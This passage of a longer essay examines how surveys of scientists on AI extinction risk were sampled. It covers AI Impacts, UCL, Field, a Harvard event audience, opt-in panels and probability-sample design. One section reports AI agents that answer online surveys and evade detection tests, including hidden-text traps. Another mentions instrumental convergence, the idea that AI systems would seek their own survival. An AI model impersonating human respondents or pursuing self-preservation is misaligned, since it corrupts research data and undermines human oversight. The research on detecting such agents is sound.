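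The same pattern appeared in Müller and Bostrom's four groups, where people at conferences on artificial general intelligence were the most likely to answer and the most worried. A high response rate in a network built around concern about AI may just mean that the survey reached people who care about the subject.

### A survey that mixed the two methods

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) recruited from both a list of authors and a safety network. Severin Field e-mailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) answered. Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS. He added about 100 doctoral students in machine learning, roughly 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge. Field was an ERA fellow, and the fellowship funded the survey and supplied most of the safety researchers who answered.

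Respondents rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and were not asked for a probability of extinction. The groups' averages differed sharply.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
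| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The paper's averages for safety researchers probably come from only seven people. All nine averages are multiples of one seventh, rounded to two decimal places, which would otherwise be very unlikely. A group that small, drawn mostly from one fellowship, cannot represent AI safety researchers.

Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the respondents to Field's survey who gave their occupation, too few to distort the overall results much. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If every safety researcher agreed, removing them would lower that figure to about 75%. If none of them thought that catastrophic risks were overstated, removing them would raise the share of respondents who did from 43% to about 47%. Readers can make this correction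 because Field published the groups' results separately, but they cannot do the same for people with ties to effective altruism in the tournament's headline figures.

Field acknowledges that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and suggests that splitting respondents by occupation may reduce the problem. The split does separate out people recruited through the fellowship, but it doesn't help with self-selection among the NeurIPS authors, who could have answered because they were worried and would still count as academics. The consent form told people that they would answer questions about AI safety and might read about an "AI threat model", so the subject was much more obvious than in the AI Impacts invitation. This probably attracted worried academics, but sceptics responded too, since 42% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence was too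 far off to worry about.

### Do selected people know more?

Organisers who recruit through networks can reply that they want informed opinions rather than typical ones. Safety researchers have spent years on arguments that most scientists have never read, and superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This is a good reason to take the experts more seriously about the speed of AI progress.

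It is a weaker reason to prefer their 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%. Predicting extinction also requires judgements about how governments would respond, whether an AI system could gain power over people who resisted it, and how anything could kill the inhabitants of remote islands. AI researchers have no special training in these subjects. Superforecasters may know more about the politics, but nobody has tested their accuracy on events 80 years away.

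Field argues that scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research. His least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas such as "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. But concern may instead lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about such ideas. Field also gave respondents a short text to read, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. This result doesn't support his explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, since a few minutes of reading may not have the same effect as years of study. The safety researchers knew less than the other groups about some standard ideas in machine learning.

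If the defence is right, specialists' answers help to show how dangerous AI is. Someone deciding how to prepare for advanced AI may learn more from 50 well-chosen specialists than from 5,000 random scientists, most of whom have never studied the subject. But the specialists' answers do not show what scientists in general believe, because unusual knowledge is one of the things that makes specialists unrepresentative. Karger draws a similar distinction about his own tournament. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, he said he would have liked to start with 2,000 people selected in a specific way and sample from them, and he gave the AI Impacts surveys as an example of work that begins with a defined group.

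## What can open calls, event audiences and opt-in panels show?

Some organisers take answers from whoever volunteers instead of defining a group of scientists to sample from. In an open call, they share a link on mailing lists and in group chats, and anyone who sees it can respond. At an event, they question people who have come to hear about the subject. On a commercial panel, they pay a company for answers from people who have signed up to take surveys for small rewards. All of these are opt-in samples, but they tend to have different problems. An open call may reach only one community, an event attracts people who care about its theme, and payment attracts some people who do not care what the questions are.

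### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience answered an anonymous questionnaire before and after the event.

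About 180 people came to the event. Of these, 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 answered afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people. Before the event, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, and the average was 50.5%. Published AI researchers' earlier answers to the AI Impacts question that Kestin and Soares adapted had a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%.

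They suggest several reasons for the gap. Their respondents had chosen to attend and came from a different population, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years since the AI Impacts survey. They had also changed the question, telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which rules out some ways humanity might avoid a disaster. They offered seven ranges instead of asking for a number, and people who were unsure may have settled on the middle one, 40% to 60%, which was labelled as roughly a coin flip.

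Another question helps to separate these reasons because it used the exact wording of a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the event, 93% of the matched respondents agreed. In earlier polls, 70% of US voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same statement, so different wording cannot explain the gap. Opinions may have changed since those polls, but the decision to attend probably explains a large part of it.

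In the matched sample, 57% put the risk at 40% or more. If 10% of the people who heard about the event would have done so, self-selection could explain the result if these worried people were about 12 times as likely as the others to come and answer both questionnaires. That ratio is believable for an evening about a book with that title, though it would be extraordinary in an e-mailed survey about "the future of AI progress".

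Most of this audience were not scientists. Of the 89 matched respondents, 8 were faculty or academic researchers, 9 were graduate, professional or postdoctoral students, and 23 worked in science outside universities.

The before-and-after comparison is more informative because it compares each person's two answers. After the event, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 kept the same one. The average rose to 56.9% and the median to the 60% to 80% range. People who had known less about the subject changed their answers more.

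| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

An unusual audience can't by itself produce a change like this, but pressure to give higher numbers after hearing the talk could. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this possibility, although anonymity should have reduced the pressure. Forty people answered only the first questionnaire. If none of them changed their minds, the share who raised their estimate falls from 33% to 22%. The study also had no comparison group and did not test whether the change lasted. Field's respondents hardly changed their opinions after reading a short text. An hour with a speaker may be more persuasive,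 or people who choose to attend a talk may be easier to persuade.

Before the Harvard event, people who knew little about the subject were about as worried as people who knew a lot, and they may well have come because they were worried. This weakens AI Impacts' argument that respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines were unlikely to have taken part in its surveys out of fear. The argument is still useful, though, because the AI Impacts invitation was much vaguer than the title of Soares's book.

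### Open calls to researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people to gather its whole community's opinions for a report on the future of AI research. According to AAAI (2025), 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America. The report's introduction does not give the number of invitations, so readers cannot calculate a response rate from it.

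Respondents then selected themselves a second time, by choosing which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning, but 31% chose embodied AI, which concerns machines that act in the physical world. Of the people who answered on embodied AI, 74% called it at least somewhat relevant to their own research. If nobody who skipped the topic would have called it relevant, the share among all 475 respondents would be 23%. The chapter on embodied AI includes a warning about this bias.

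Probably only about 160 people, a third of the total, answered the questions on ethics and safety, since nearly all the percentages in that chapter are multiples of 1/160. Of those respondents, 75% named misinformation as a pressing ethical challenge, 59% privacy and 49% responsibility. The chapter discusses the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity, but its summary of the answers doesn't include how likely respondents thought this was.

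On another question, TechSpot reported that 70% of respondents opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms are in place. This does not show that they thought extinction unlikely, because someone might put the risk of extinction at 10% and still oppose a halt if she doubts that governments could enforce it.

News coverage again made the group sound broader than it was. Live Science reported the result about scaling up current methods under the headline *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, although the respondents were volunteers from the AAAI community.

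*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) presents answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs, collected through a more informal open call. The three MIT mathematicians put up a Google form on 17 September 2026 and asked colleagues at other universities to forward it to their departments. The form also spread by word of mouth and through conference group chats until they closed it on 8 October. About 85% of the respondents were graduate students, and most were in the United States. They came from nearly 60 institutions, with an average of four to five people from each.

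In the survey, 69.9% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. A student who is thinking of leaving because of AI has a good reason to fill in a form about AI, while a contented one may ignore it. If people who had become less likely to stay were twice as likely to answer as the rest, the true share would be 54%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 44%.

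Brandenberger and colleagues call their survey an informal temperature check, not rigorous data collection. They say that their own views may have influenced the questions and the groups they contacted, and they warn against general claims about what mathematicians believe. The timing also limits the results, because nearly all the answers arrived before OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems on 6 October.

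None of the multiple-choice questions asked for a probability of human extinction. Some respondents raised the subject in their written comments, including one who wondered with worry whether there would still be people to do mathematics in ten years. Counting such comments would not show how many respondents shared the fear, because someone could have it without mentioning it on a form about mathematics.

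### Why commercial panels contain few verified scientists

A commercial panel can supply thousands of answers within days, but few of its members are likely to be research scientists, because scientists are a small part of the population and the rewards are too low to attract many of them. *A New Age of Enlightenment?* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024), a study of AI's likely effects by 2040, used a probability panel for the US public but canvassed experts separately.

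Panel companies generally have to rely on what members tell them about their jobs, and false claims can easily outnumber true ones. If one panel member in 200 were a scientist and 5% of the others claimed to be one, about ten of every eleven people recorded as scientists would not be scientists.

A false-claim rate of 5% is plausible. In a 2022 experiment described in Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true figure rounds to zero. People may make such claims to qualify for more surveys, or they may answer "yes" to everything.

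Careless answers especially distort results when few people hold a given opinion. A December 2023 opt-in poll reported that 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center asked the same question of a panel recruited by random sampling, 3% agreed. Careless answers could also badly distort an estimate of extinction risk. If 90% of respondents are genuine and give an average of 6%, and the rest pick numbers at random between 0% and 100%, the published average will be about 10.4%.

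The centre has also tested opt-in samples on questions with known answers. In 2021 it gave the same questionnaire to about 30,000 American adults, half of them from three opt-in samples and half from three probability panels. It compared the results with 28 benchmarks from sources such as government surveys and official vote counts. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the probability panels. For adults under 30, the errors were 11.2 and 3.6 points.

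Random recruitment did not always produce more accurate estimates. All three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 percentage points, probably because they contained too many politically engaged people. Two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the true figure.

Careless respondents are hard to remove from opt-in surveys. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three methods of removing them on 11,114 American adults who took an opt-in survey in November 2024. One method used trap questions, and 18% of respondents failed at least one. For example, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from an agency that closed in 1920.

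Before any screening, 7% of respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 other questions. Removing people who failed the trap questions reduced this to 1%. Checking names and addresses against voter records increased it to 12%, partly because many honest people had refused to give their details. A company that tried to verify scientists by asking for their names and universities might lose genuine scientists in the same way.

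Mercer also found that a result can be accurate because two errors offset each other. The unscreened sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% each, only 2 points below Trump's actual share. The genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, but careless respondents disproportionately said they had voted for Trump. When trap questions removed many of the careless respondents, Harris led by 3 points.

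### Answers written by AI

AI agents can now take surveys too. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built one that gave coherent answers and passed his checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that passing one survey is much easier than keeping up a convincing account on a platform that monitors its members. (One of the five works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it.)

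Later evidence suggests that the problem depends heavily on the platform. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that worked best. One examined typing patterns, and another hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five, while every commercial agent with simple instructions failed.

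On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that used Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some failures may have come from people who looked up or pasted answers, so these rates are not exact counts of AI agents. Still, the suspect answers made respondents seem more accepting of using AI to complete surveys.

An agent designed with full knowledge of the tests escaped detection every time. The researchers did not consider it much of a threat, because it cost $6.23 to run and participants earned $1. But AI Impacts paid its respondents $50, and at that rate running such an agent would be very profitable on any survey of scientists with an open link. AI Impacts had some protection because it invited named authors, though an invited author could still ask a chatbot to answer for her.

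### What volunteers are good for

Organisers can't use any of these samples to estimate how common a view is among scientists, but they can use them to collect arguments, since one person is enough to show that an argument exists. Several of the young mathematicians wrote that worries about their field seemed minor beside the danger to humanity. One felt odd ticking any of the other boxes in a list of concerns. A survey designer could learn from this that a checklist may understate ordinary worries among people who fear extinction.

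Organisers who want people's own arguments also need to know whether respondents wrote them themselves. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have been rearranging their own text, but others were probably using a chatbot.

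Volunteers can also help test wording before a survey goes to a proper sample. An organiser could ask 20 of them what they think "severe disempowerment" means. If several say unemployment, the question needs rewriting, even if the volunteers are unrepresentative.

Self-selected audiences can also be used for randomised comparisons. Kestin and Soares could have shown only a random half of their audience the assumption that AI companies proceed unimpeded. Self-selection could not have explained a clear difference between the halves, just as it could not explain one between the randomly assigned wordings in the AI Impacts survey. With 129 people, the margin of error on the difference would have been roughly 10 points if the standard deviation of their answers was 28 points, so only a large effect would have stood out.

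The size of an effect can still depend on who volunteers. In Mercer's survey, 43% of respondents opposed letting undocumented immigrants stay legally when that option came first, and 34% did when it came second. After he removed people who failed the trap questions, the gap shrank from 9 points to 4. So if a change of wording adds 10 points to volunteers' estimates of extinction risk, an organiser has good reason to test it on scientists, but the effect on their estimates may be a different size.

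## Why do two large surveys of AI researchers seem to disagree?

The 2023 AI Impacts survey and the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues both reached thousands of AI researchers by e-mail but have left readers with opposite impressions. The median AI Impacts respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. When O'Donovan's team asked researchers what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, a member of O'Donovan's team, wrote, "Our survey suggests not".

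The two surveys asked different questions, so the same researcher could truthfully have given both answers. The teams also recruited in different ways, but the different results don't by themselves show that one team reached the wrong people.

### Where the 3% comes from

O'Donovan's team at University College London (UCL) drew 99,516 names at random from its list of 165,226 arXiv authors and sent each person an invitation and two reminders. The survey was in English and ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Respondents were not paid.

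O'Donovan and colleagues call this a "purposive, convenience sampling approach". A purposive sample consists of people the researchers judge suitable, and a convenience sample consists of people who are easy to reach. Neither term fits a random draw that gave each author on the list about a 60% chance of an invitation. If the team had an address for everyone on the list, this was a probability sample of the list, much like the AI Impacts samples. The label may refer to how the team built the list, because no ready-made list of AI researchers existed and the team had to choose which arXiv categories to include.

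The 3% comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers by hand after trying software and finding it unhelpful. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and allowed up to three for each answer. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement. The team does not report how often a second coder would have agreed with the first.

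The table shows the four largest categories, followed by five that have some connection with extinction or loss of control.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control (whether AI follows human values and stays under human control) | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
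| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The AI Impacts question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, but the UCL team counted disempowerment separately from existential risk. They also counted alignment and control separately, although many people who fear extinction from AI expect it to follow from a loss of control. The last five categories add up to 12%. Some answers may fall into more than one of them, so the share of researchers with a worry of this kind is between 4% and 12%. Not all of these researchers had a catastrophe in mind. One answer under "advanced AI" was "I think the most interesting one is AGI."

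Malicious use also complicates the comparison. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a deadly virus could reasonably include that risk when answering the AI Impacts question, which covered extinction from AI advances of any kind. The UCL coders would probably have put her answer under malicious use. Karanam notes that few of the people who worried about misuse described a specific case, so nobody can tell how many were thinking of mass death. At least one was not, and wrote that rogue superintelligence was no worry compared with what people do with far more "stupid" AI.

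### One survey, several response rates

The two teams quote different response rates for the UCL survey. The table lists the three possible rates for that survey alongside those for AI Impacts, all as a share of everyone the organisers e-mailed.

| What counts as an answer | UCL, 2024 (99,516 e-mailed) | AI Impacts, 2023 (20,066 e-mailed) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening or starting the survey | 7,595 (7.6%) | 3,270 (16.3%) |
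| Finishing it | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (13.2%) |
| Inclusion in the analysis | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (13.8%) |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% and cite AAPOR's Response Rate 6, which counts partly completed questionnaires as responses. Their count is broader than that definition because it includes everyone who started, however few questions they answered. Of those who started, 2,277 did not finish, and the team does not say how far they got.

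In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace gives the UCL survey a response rate of 4% and her own survey 15%. The 4% matches the number of people in the UCL analysis, while the 15% includes anyone who answered a question and excludes bounced e-mails. Because the 4% is the stricter measure, her response rate looks about three and a half times as high. It is still between two and two and a half times as high when both surveys are compared by how many people started or by how many finished. AI Impacts' $50 payment probably helped.

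The most suitable figure for judging the 3% result is 3.7%, the share of invited people who answered the open question (3,718 people). The 7.6% and 4% figures aren't mistakes, but neither is quite right for this purpose.

### A 5% chance and a greater worry

A researcher might think that AI has a 5% chance of eventually wiping out humanity and that it will almost certainly fill the next election campaign with fake videos. If AI Impacts asks her for the probability of extinction, she says 5%. If the UCL team asks for the one thing that worries her most, she may well write "misinformation", because it is closer and she is surer of it. The 5% is a probability, while the 3% is the share of people who put existential risk ahead of every other worry.

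Respondents to the UCL survey's open question could name so many different worries that every category got a small share. Only 8.8% of answers mentioned misinformation and 4.0% mentioned privacy. But when respondents could tick several harms from a list, 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, and 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent (Tech Brew, 2025). The 3.4% for existential risk in the open question therefore can't show that AI researchers are unconcerned about extinction.

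The AI Impacts survey also contains evidence that the two results are compatible, from the same group of researchers that produced the 5% median. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Misinformation ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked only seventh by the share choosing "extreme" concern. Asked another question, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research "almost entirely" or "to a large extent".

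Grace makes a similar point when listing limitations in AI Impacts' FAQ. She writes that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about issues other than extinction, and that some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. She thinks shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" could be misleading, because people may have had other kinds of severe disempowerment in mind.

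The American public shows the same pattern. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%. Yet polling suggests that they are much less concerned about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate.

The two results are harder to reconcile for the most worried researchers. One in ten AI Impacts respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 25% chance. If the UCL respondents held the same views, about two thirds of those who were this worried must have named something other than existential risk as their greatest worry. That would be surprising, unless many of them wrote about alignment, loss of control or disempowerment, which the UCL team counted separately. The samples may also differ a little, but this separate counting could account for most of the gap.

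### Percentages and odds

The AI Impacts result also depends on whether people can express a small chance as a percentage. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with members of the public, alongside the 2022 tournament that Karger and colleagues ran for experts and superforecasters.

The institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific and asked them to estimate the risk of human extinction as a percentage. Their median estimates were 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. The institute then showed the same people ten events of known probability, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It asked for their estimates again, this time in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million for AI, which is 600,000 times lower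 than before, and to 1 in 15 million for any cause.

The institute changed two things at once, the format of the answer and the examples, so either could have caused the drop. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) describes evidence that people find "1 in 20" more alarming than 5%. Someone answering in odds might therefore choose a smaller chance to express the same level of fear, but this is very unlikely to explain an answer 600,000 times smaller. The examples probably mattered more. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger says that when the institute removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have been bad at judging small probabilities, or they may just have meant that the risk was very low.

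Percentages can be just as poor a guide to what someone means. Karger recalls that when a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, about extinction from AI, she called herself an optimist and then put the chance at about 15%.

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace doubts that this effect explains her survey's 5%. She argues that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if those answers stood for tiny chances too. These arguments are reasonable, but they apply equally well to the college graduates, whose median for extinction from any cause was also 5% and still fell to 1 in 15 million.

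Grace's other arguments are stronger. As far as she knows, researchers have seen this effect only once, and it may not occur among people with a lot of mathematical training. If it were common, she would expect people to lower their estimates as they thought more about the subject and came across other rare events. But AI researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those who had thought less, though some of them presumably thought about it a lot because they were worried. Grace adds that even if researchers gave tiny numbers when answering in odds, those numbers would not necessarily be more reliable than the percentages.

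Repeating the experiment with AI researchers would be the simplest way to find out. In September 2024 Karger said the institute had not yet tried it on experts or superforecasters.

AI researchers do react to the format of other questions. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two formats. Some estimated how likely machines were to outperform humans at every task within a given number of years, and others estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability. The first group put an even chance 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. If a change of format only doubled or halved researchers' estimates of extinction risk, the effect would be much smaller than the drop among the college graduates, but it could still turn a 5% median into 2.5% or 10% with the same respondents.

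### What each team says about the other

O'Donovan and colleagues write that AI Impacts framed its survey in ways that "undermine the value of its findings". They object that it treated AI researchers as having special access to the future, and that asking for a probability of extinction reveals little about how varied or uncertain researchers' opinions are. They also say this approach leaves no room for other ideas of what is risky, and point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

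This criticism is fair to news stories that report only the 5%, but less fair to the survey as a whole, which also covered other concerns and let people add their own scenario. Grace and colleagues also published the wide range of answers and reported that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The UCL team's open question has one clear advantage, because respondents could name worries that neither team had thought of.

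Grace's objections are mostly about sampling. She criticises the low response rate and says that the UCL team was not transparent about how it chose its survey population, did not appear to report any effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, and apparently excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. She published these objections on AI Impacts' blog on 31 October 2025, after the team's first report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), but before its paper of March 2026.

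The paper answers some of these objections. It gives the arXiv categories and dates and describes the random draw, so the choice of population is fairly clear. It also reports that the team analysed only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form, so the 1,058 excluded ones presumably lacked that tick.

Grace's point about nonresponse bias still stands. The UCL team sent reminders but, unlike AI Impacts, does not report comparing the people who answered with those who did not. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that some self-selection probably occurred, and that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly typical of AI researchers. In a footnote, they call Grace's criticism "interesting" and refer readers to it, but do not reply in detail.

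### Asking both samples the same question

Self-selection could have changed the 3% figure somewhat. If people who worry most about existential risk were half as likely as others to take the UCL survey, the true share would be 6.6%. If they were a third as likely, it would be 9.6%. The sample's mix of opinions about AGI also affects the figure, but not by much. Among respondents who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not, so even a sample made up entirely of people who think AGI inevitable would produce a figure of about 5%.

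The UCL respondents may still be more or less worried about extinction than the AI Impacts respondents, because the two teams used different lists and only AI Impacts paid participants. Comparing 5% with 3% can't settle this, because both the question and the sample differed between the surveys.

To separate the effect of the sample from that of the questions, the organisers would have to ask both kinds of sample the same questions in the same month. They could write to random groups of authors from the arXiv list and the six venues, and ask everyone an open question about their greatest worry and a question about the probability of extinction. A random half of each group could answer the open question first, in case mentioning extinction influences the answer. With about 1,300 respondents from each list, the difference between the groups in the share giving extinction at least a 5% chance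 would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

If the arXiv authors turned out to be less worried, the cause could be who was on the list or who chose to answer. The organisers could test the effect of payment by offering $50 to a random half of the people on each list. Until somebody asks both samples the same question, the difference between the surveys' results is not evidence that either team reached an unrepresentative group of researchers.

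## How would one draw a probability sample of scientists by discipline?

Asking authors from arXiv and from the six AI venues the same question would help explain why those two surveys differ, but it would not show what chemists or geologists believe. To find that out, an organiser would have to define "scientist", find a list of scientists, divide it by discipline and draw names at random from each discipline. No survey seems to have done this with a question about extinction, but researchers have tried most of the steps in surveys on other subjects.

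### Who counts as a scientist?

Organisers could define a scientist as anyone who has recently published research, works at a university or holds a doctorate in a science. These groups only partly overlap. *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 government survey of US scientists and engineers with doctorates, in which only 42% worked at educational institutions, while 37% worked for businesses and 15% for non-profit organisations or government agencies.

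Requiring a doctorate would exclude more scientists in some countries than in others. *A Global Lab* (Ecklund, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) surveyed junior and senior biologists and physicists at universities and research institutes in eight regions. In France, 96% of respondents had a PhD, compared with 62% in the United States and 55% in Italy.

The choice of which scientists to survey can change the result even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose a country has 100,000 people with science doctorates, 42,000 of them in universities. Among those in universities, 35% are concerned, meaning that they give extinction from AI at least a 10% chance, and 80% have published in the past three years. Among those outside universities, 25% are concerned and 20% have published in that period.

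| Who counts as a scientist | People | Share concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a doctorate | 100,000 | 29% |
| Those who work at a university | 42,000 | 35% |
| Those who have published in the past three years | 45,200 | 32% |

Recent publication is probably the best definition of a scientist for a survey of active researchers, because it depends on what people do rather than their job title. But it leaves out industrial scientists whose employers keep their results secret, and it includes students who co-authored one paper and then left science. Organisers who care about these groups could ask respondents about their current work and report results under more than one definition.

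### Where to find a list

Bibliographic databases such as OpenAlex and Web of Science cover every discipline and record when each paper came out, so organisers can apply a publication rule directly. But they are lists of papers, and software has to infer which papers belong to the same person. *OpenAlex* (2025) reports that the database split the economist Claudia Goldin's work across three profiles. The software can also merge several people into one profile. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites a profile under the name Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications, and adds that such errors are especially common with Chinese names.

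Estimates of how many people have duplicate profiles vary widely. Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, compared OpenAlex and a rival database, Dimensions, with 30 institutions' publication records for their own staff. Of the researchers he could match, 35.1% had more than one profile in OpenAlex and 19.6% did in Dimensions. Porter works for the company that produces Dimensions, and 28 of the 30 institutions were in mainly English-speaking research systems. An earlier check, *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025), found several OpenAlex profiles for only 54 of 900 American scholars (6%) and none for 108. It covered only papers that the scholar had published as corresponding author in top-quartile journals, so it could have missed profiles that held other work.

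If Porter's figure is right, duplicates would distort a random draw of profiles. If 35% of scientists had two profiles and the rest had one, those with two would make up 52% of the draw. Organisers could drop every profile with fewer than three papers, which would remove many duplicates but also many newcomers. A safer method is to draw the names first, search by hand for each person's other profiles, and record how many each person has.

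The other difficulty is obtaining e-mail addresses. Web of Science includes them for corresponding authors, and *Loss of New Ideas* (2021) used it to build a list of about 1.5 million addresses in the United States and Europe. That team wanted active scientists in stable positions, so it kept an address only if it appeared on at least two papers from 2010 to 2019, and it ignored journals in the bottom quarter by impact factor. These rules would be a poor choice for a survey of all scientists because they favour prolific authors. Many of the older addresses would also have stopped working when their owners changed jobs.

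University staff lists avoid some of these problems. Myers and colleagues hired people to copy professors' e-mail addresses from the websites of 158 US universities, which gave them 262,343 unique addresses. A professor with 200 papers was no more likely to be on the list than one with two. However, the list included only people with "professor" in their title, so it leaves out most postdocs and doctoral students and everyone in industry. Myers and colleagues could match only about two thirds of the list to publication records.

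Even a staff list can lack e-mail addresses for most of the people on it. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues, 2026) started from a list of almost 250,000 US faculty members but had addresses for only 71,390. If the other 71% differed by 10 percentage points from those with addresses on some question, the survey's result would be about 7 points off the figure for the whole list, even if everyone with an address replied.

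Scientific societies usually know how to reach their members. In a poll of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) described in *About the Survey* (Rainie and Funk, 2015), only 1,302 of the 19,984 sampled members had no e-mail address, and the organisers wrote to them by post. Prolific authors are also no more likely than other members to be selected from a membership list, although somebody who belongs to several societies will appear more than once if organisers combine their lists. Coverage is a larger problem, because anyone can join the AAAS, whether or not they do research, and any one society includes only a minority of scientists.

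Some governments keep registers of people with doctorates. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) has a file built from a census of everyone who receives a research doctorate from an American institution. For its 2023 survey of doctorate holders, it sampled 125,262 people to represent about 1,222,400. Duplicates should be rare in such a file, and people who publish more are no more likely to be selected. But the file omits scientists working in the US who earned their doctorates abroad, and it includes people who have left science. An outside team would probably have to persuade the agency to add a question to its survey, because it could not expect to receive the names.

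For a survey of one country, the most practical plan may be to draw names from a bibliographic database and then look up each person's current address on the web. Looking up 16,800 people at three minutes each would take 840 hours, or about five months for one person. Anyone the organisers could not find would still count as part of the sample, so they would know how many people they had missed.

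### Correcting for unequal chances

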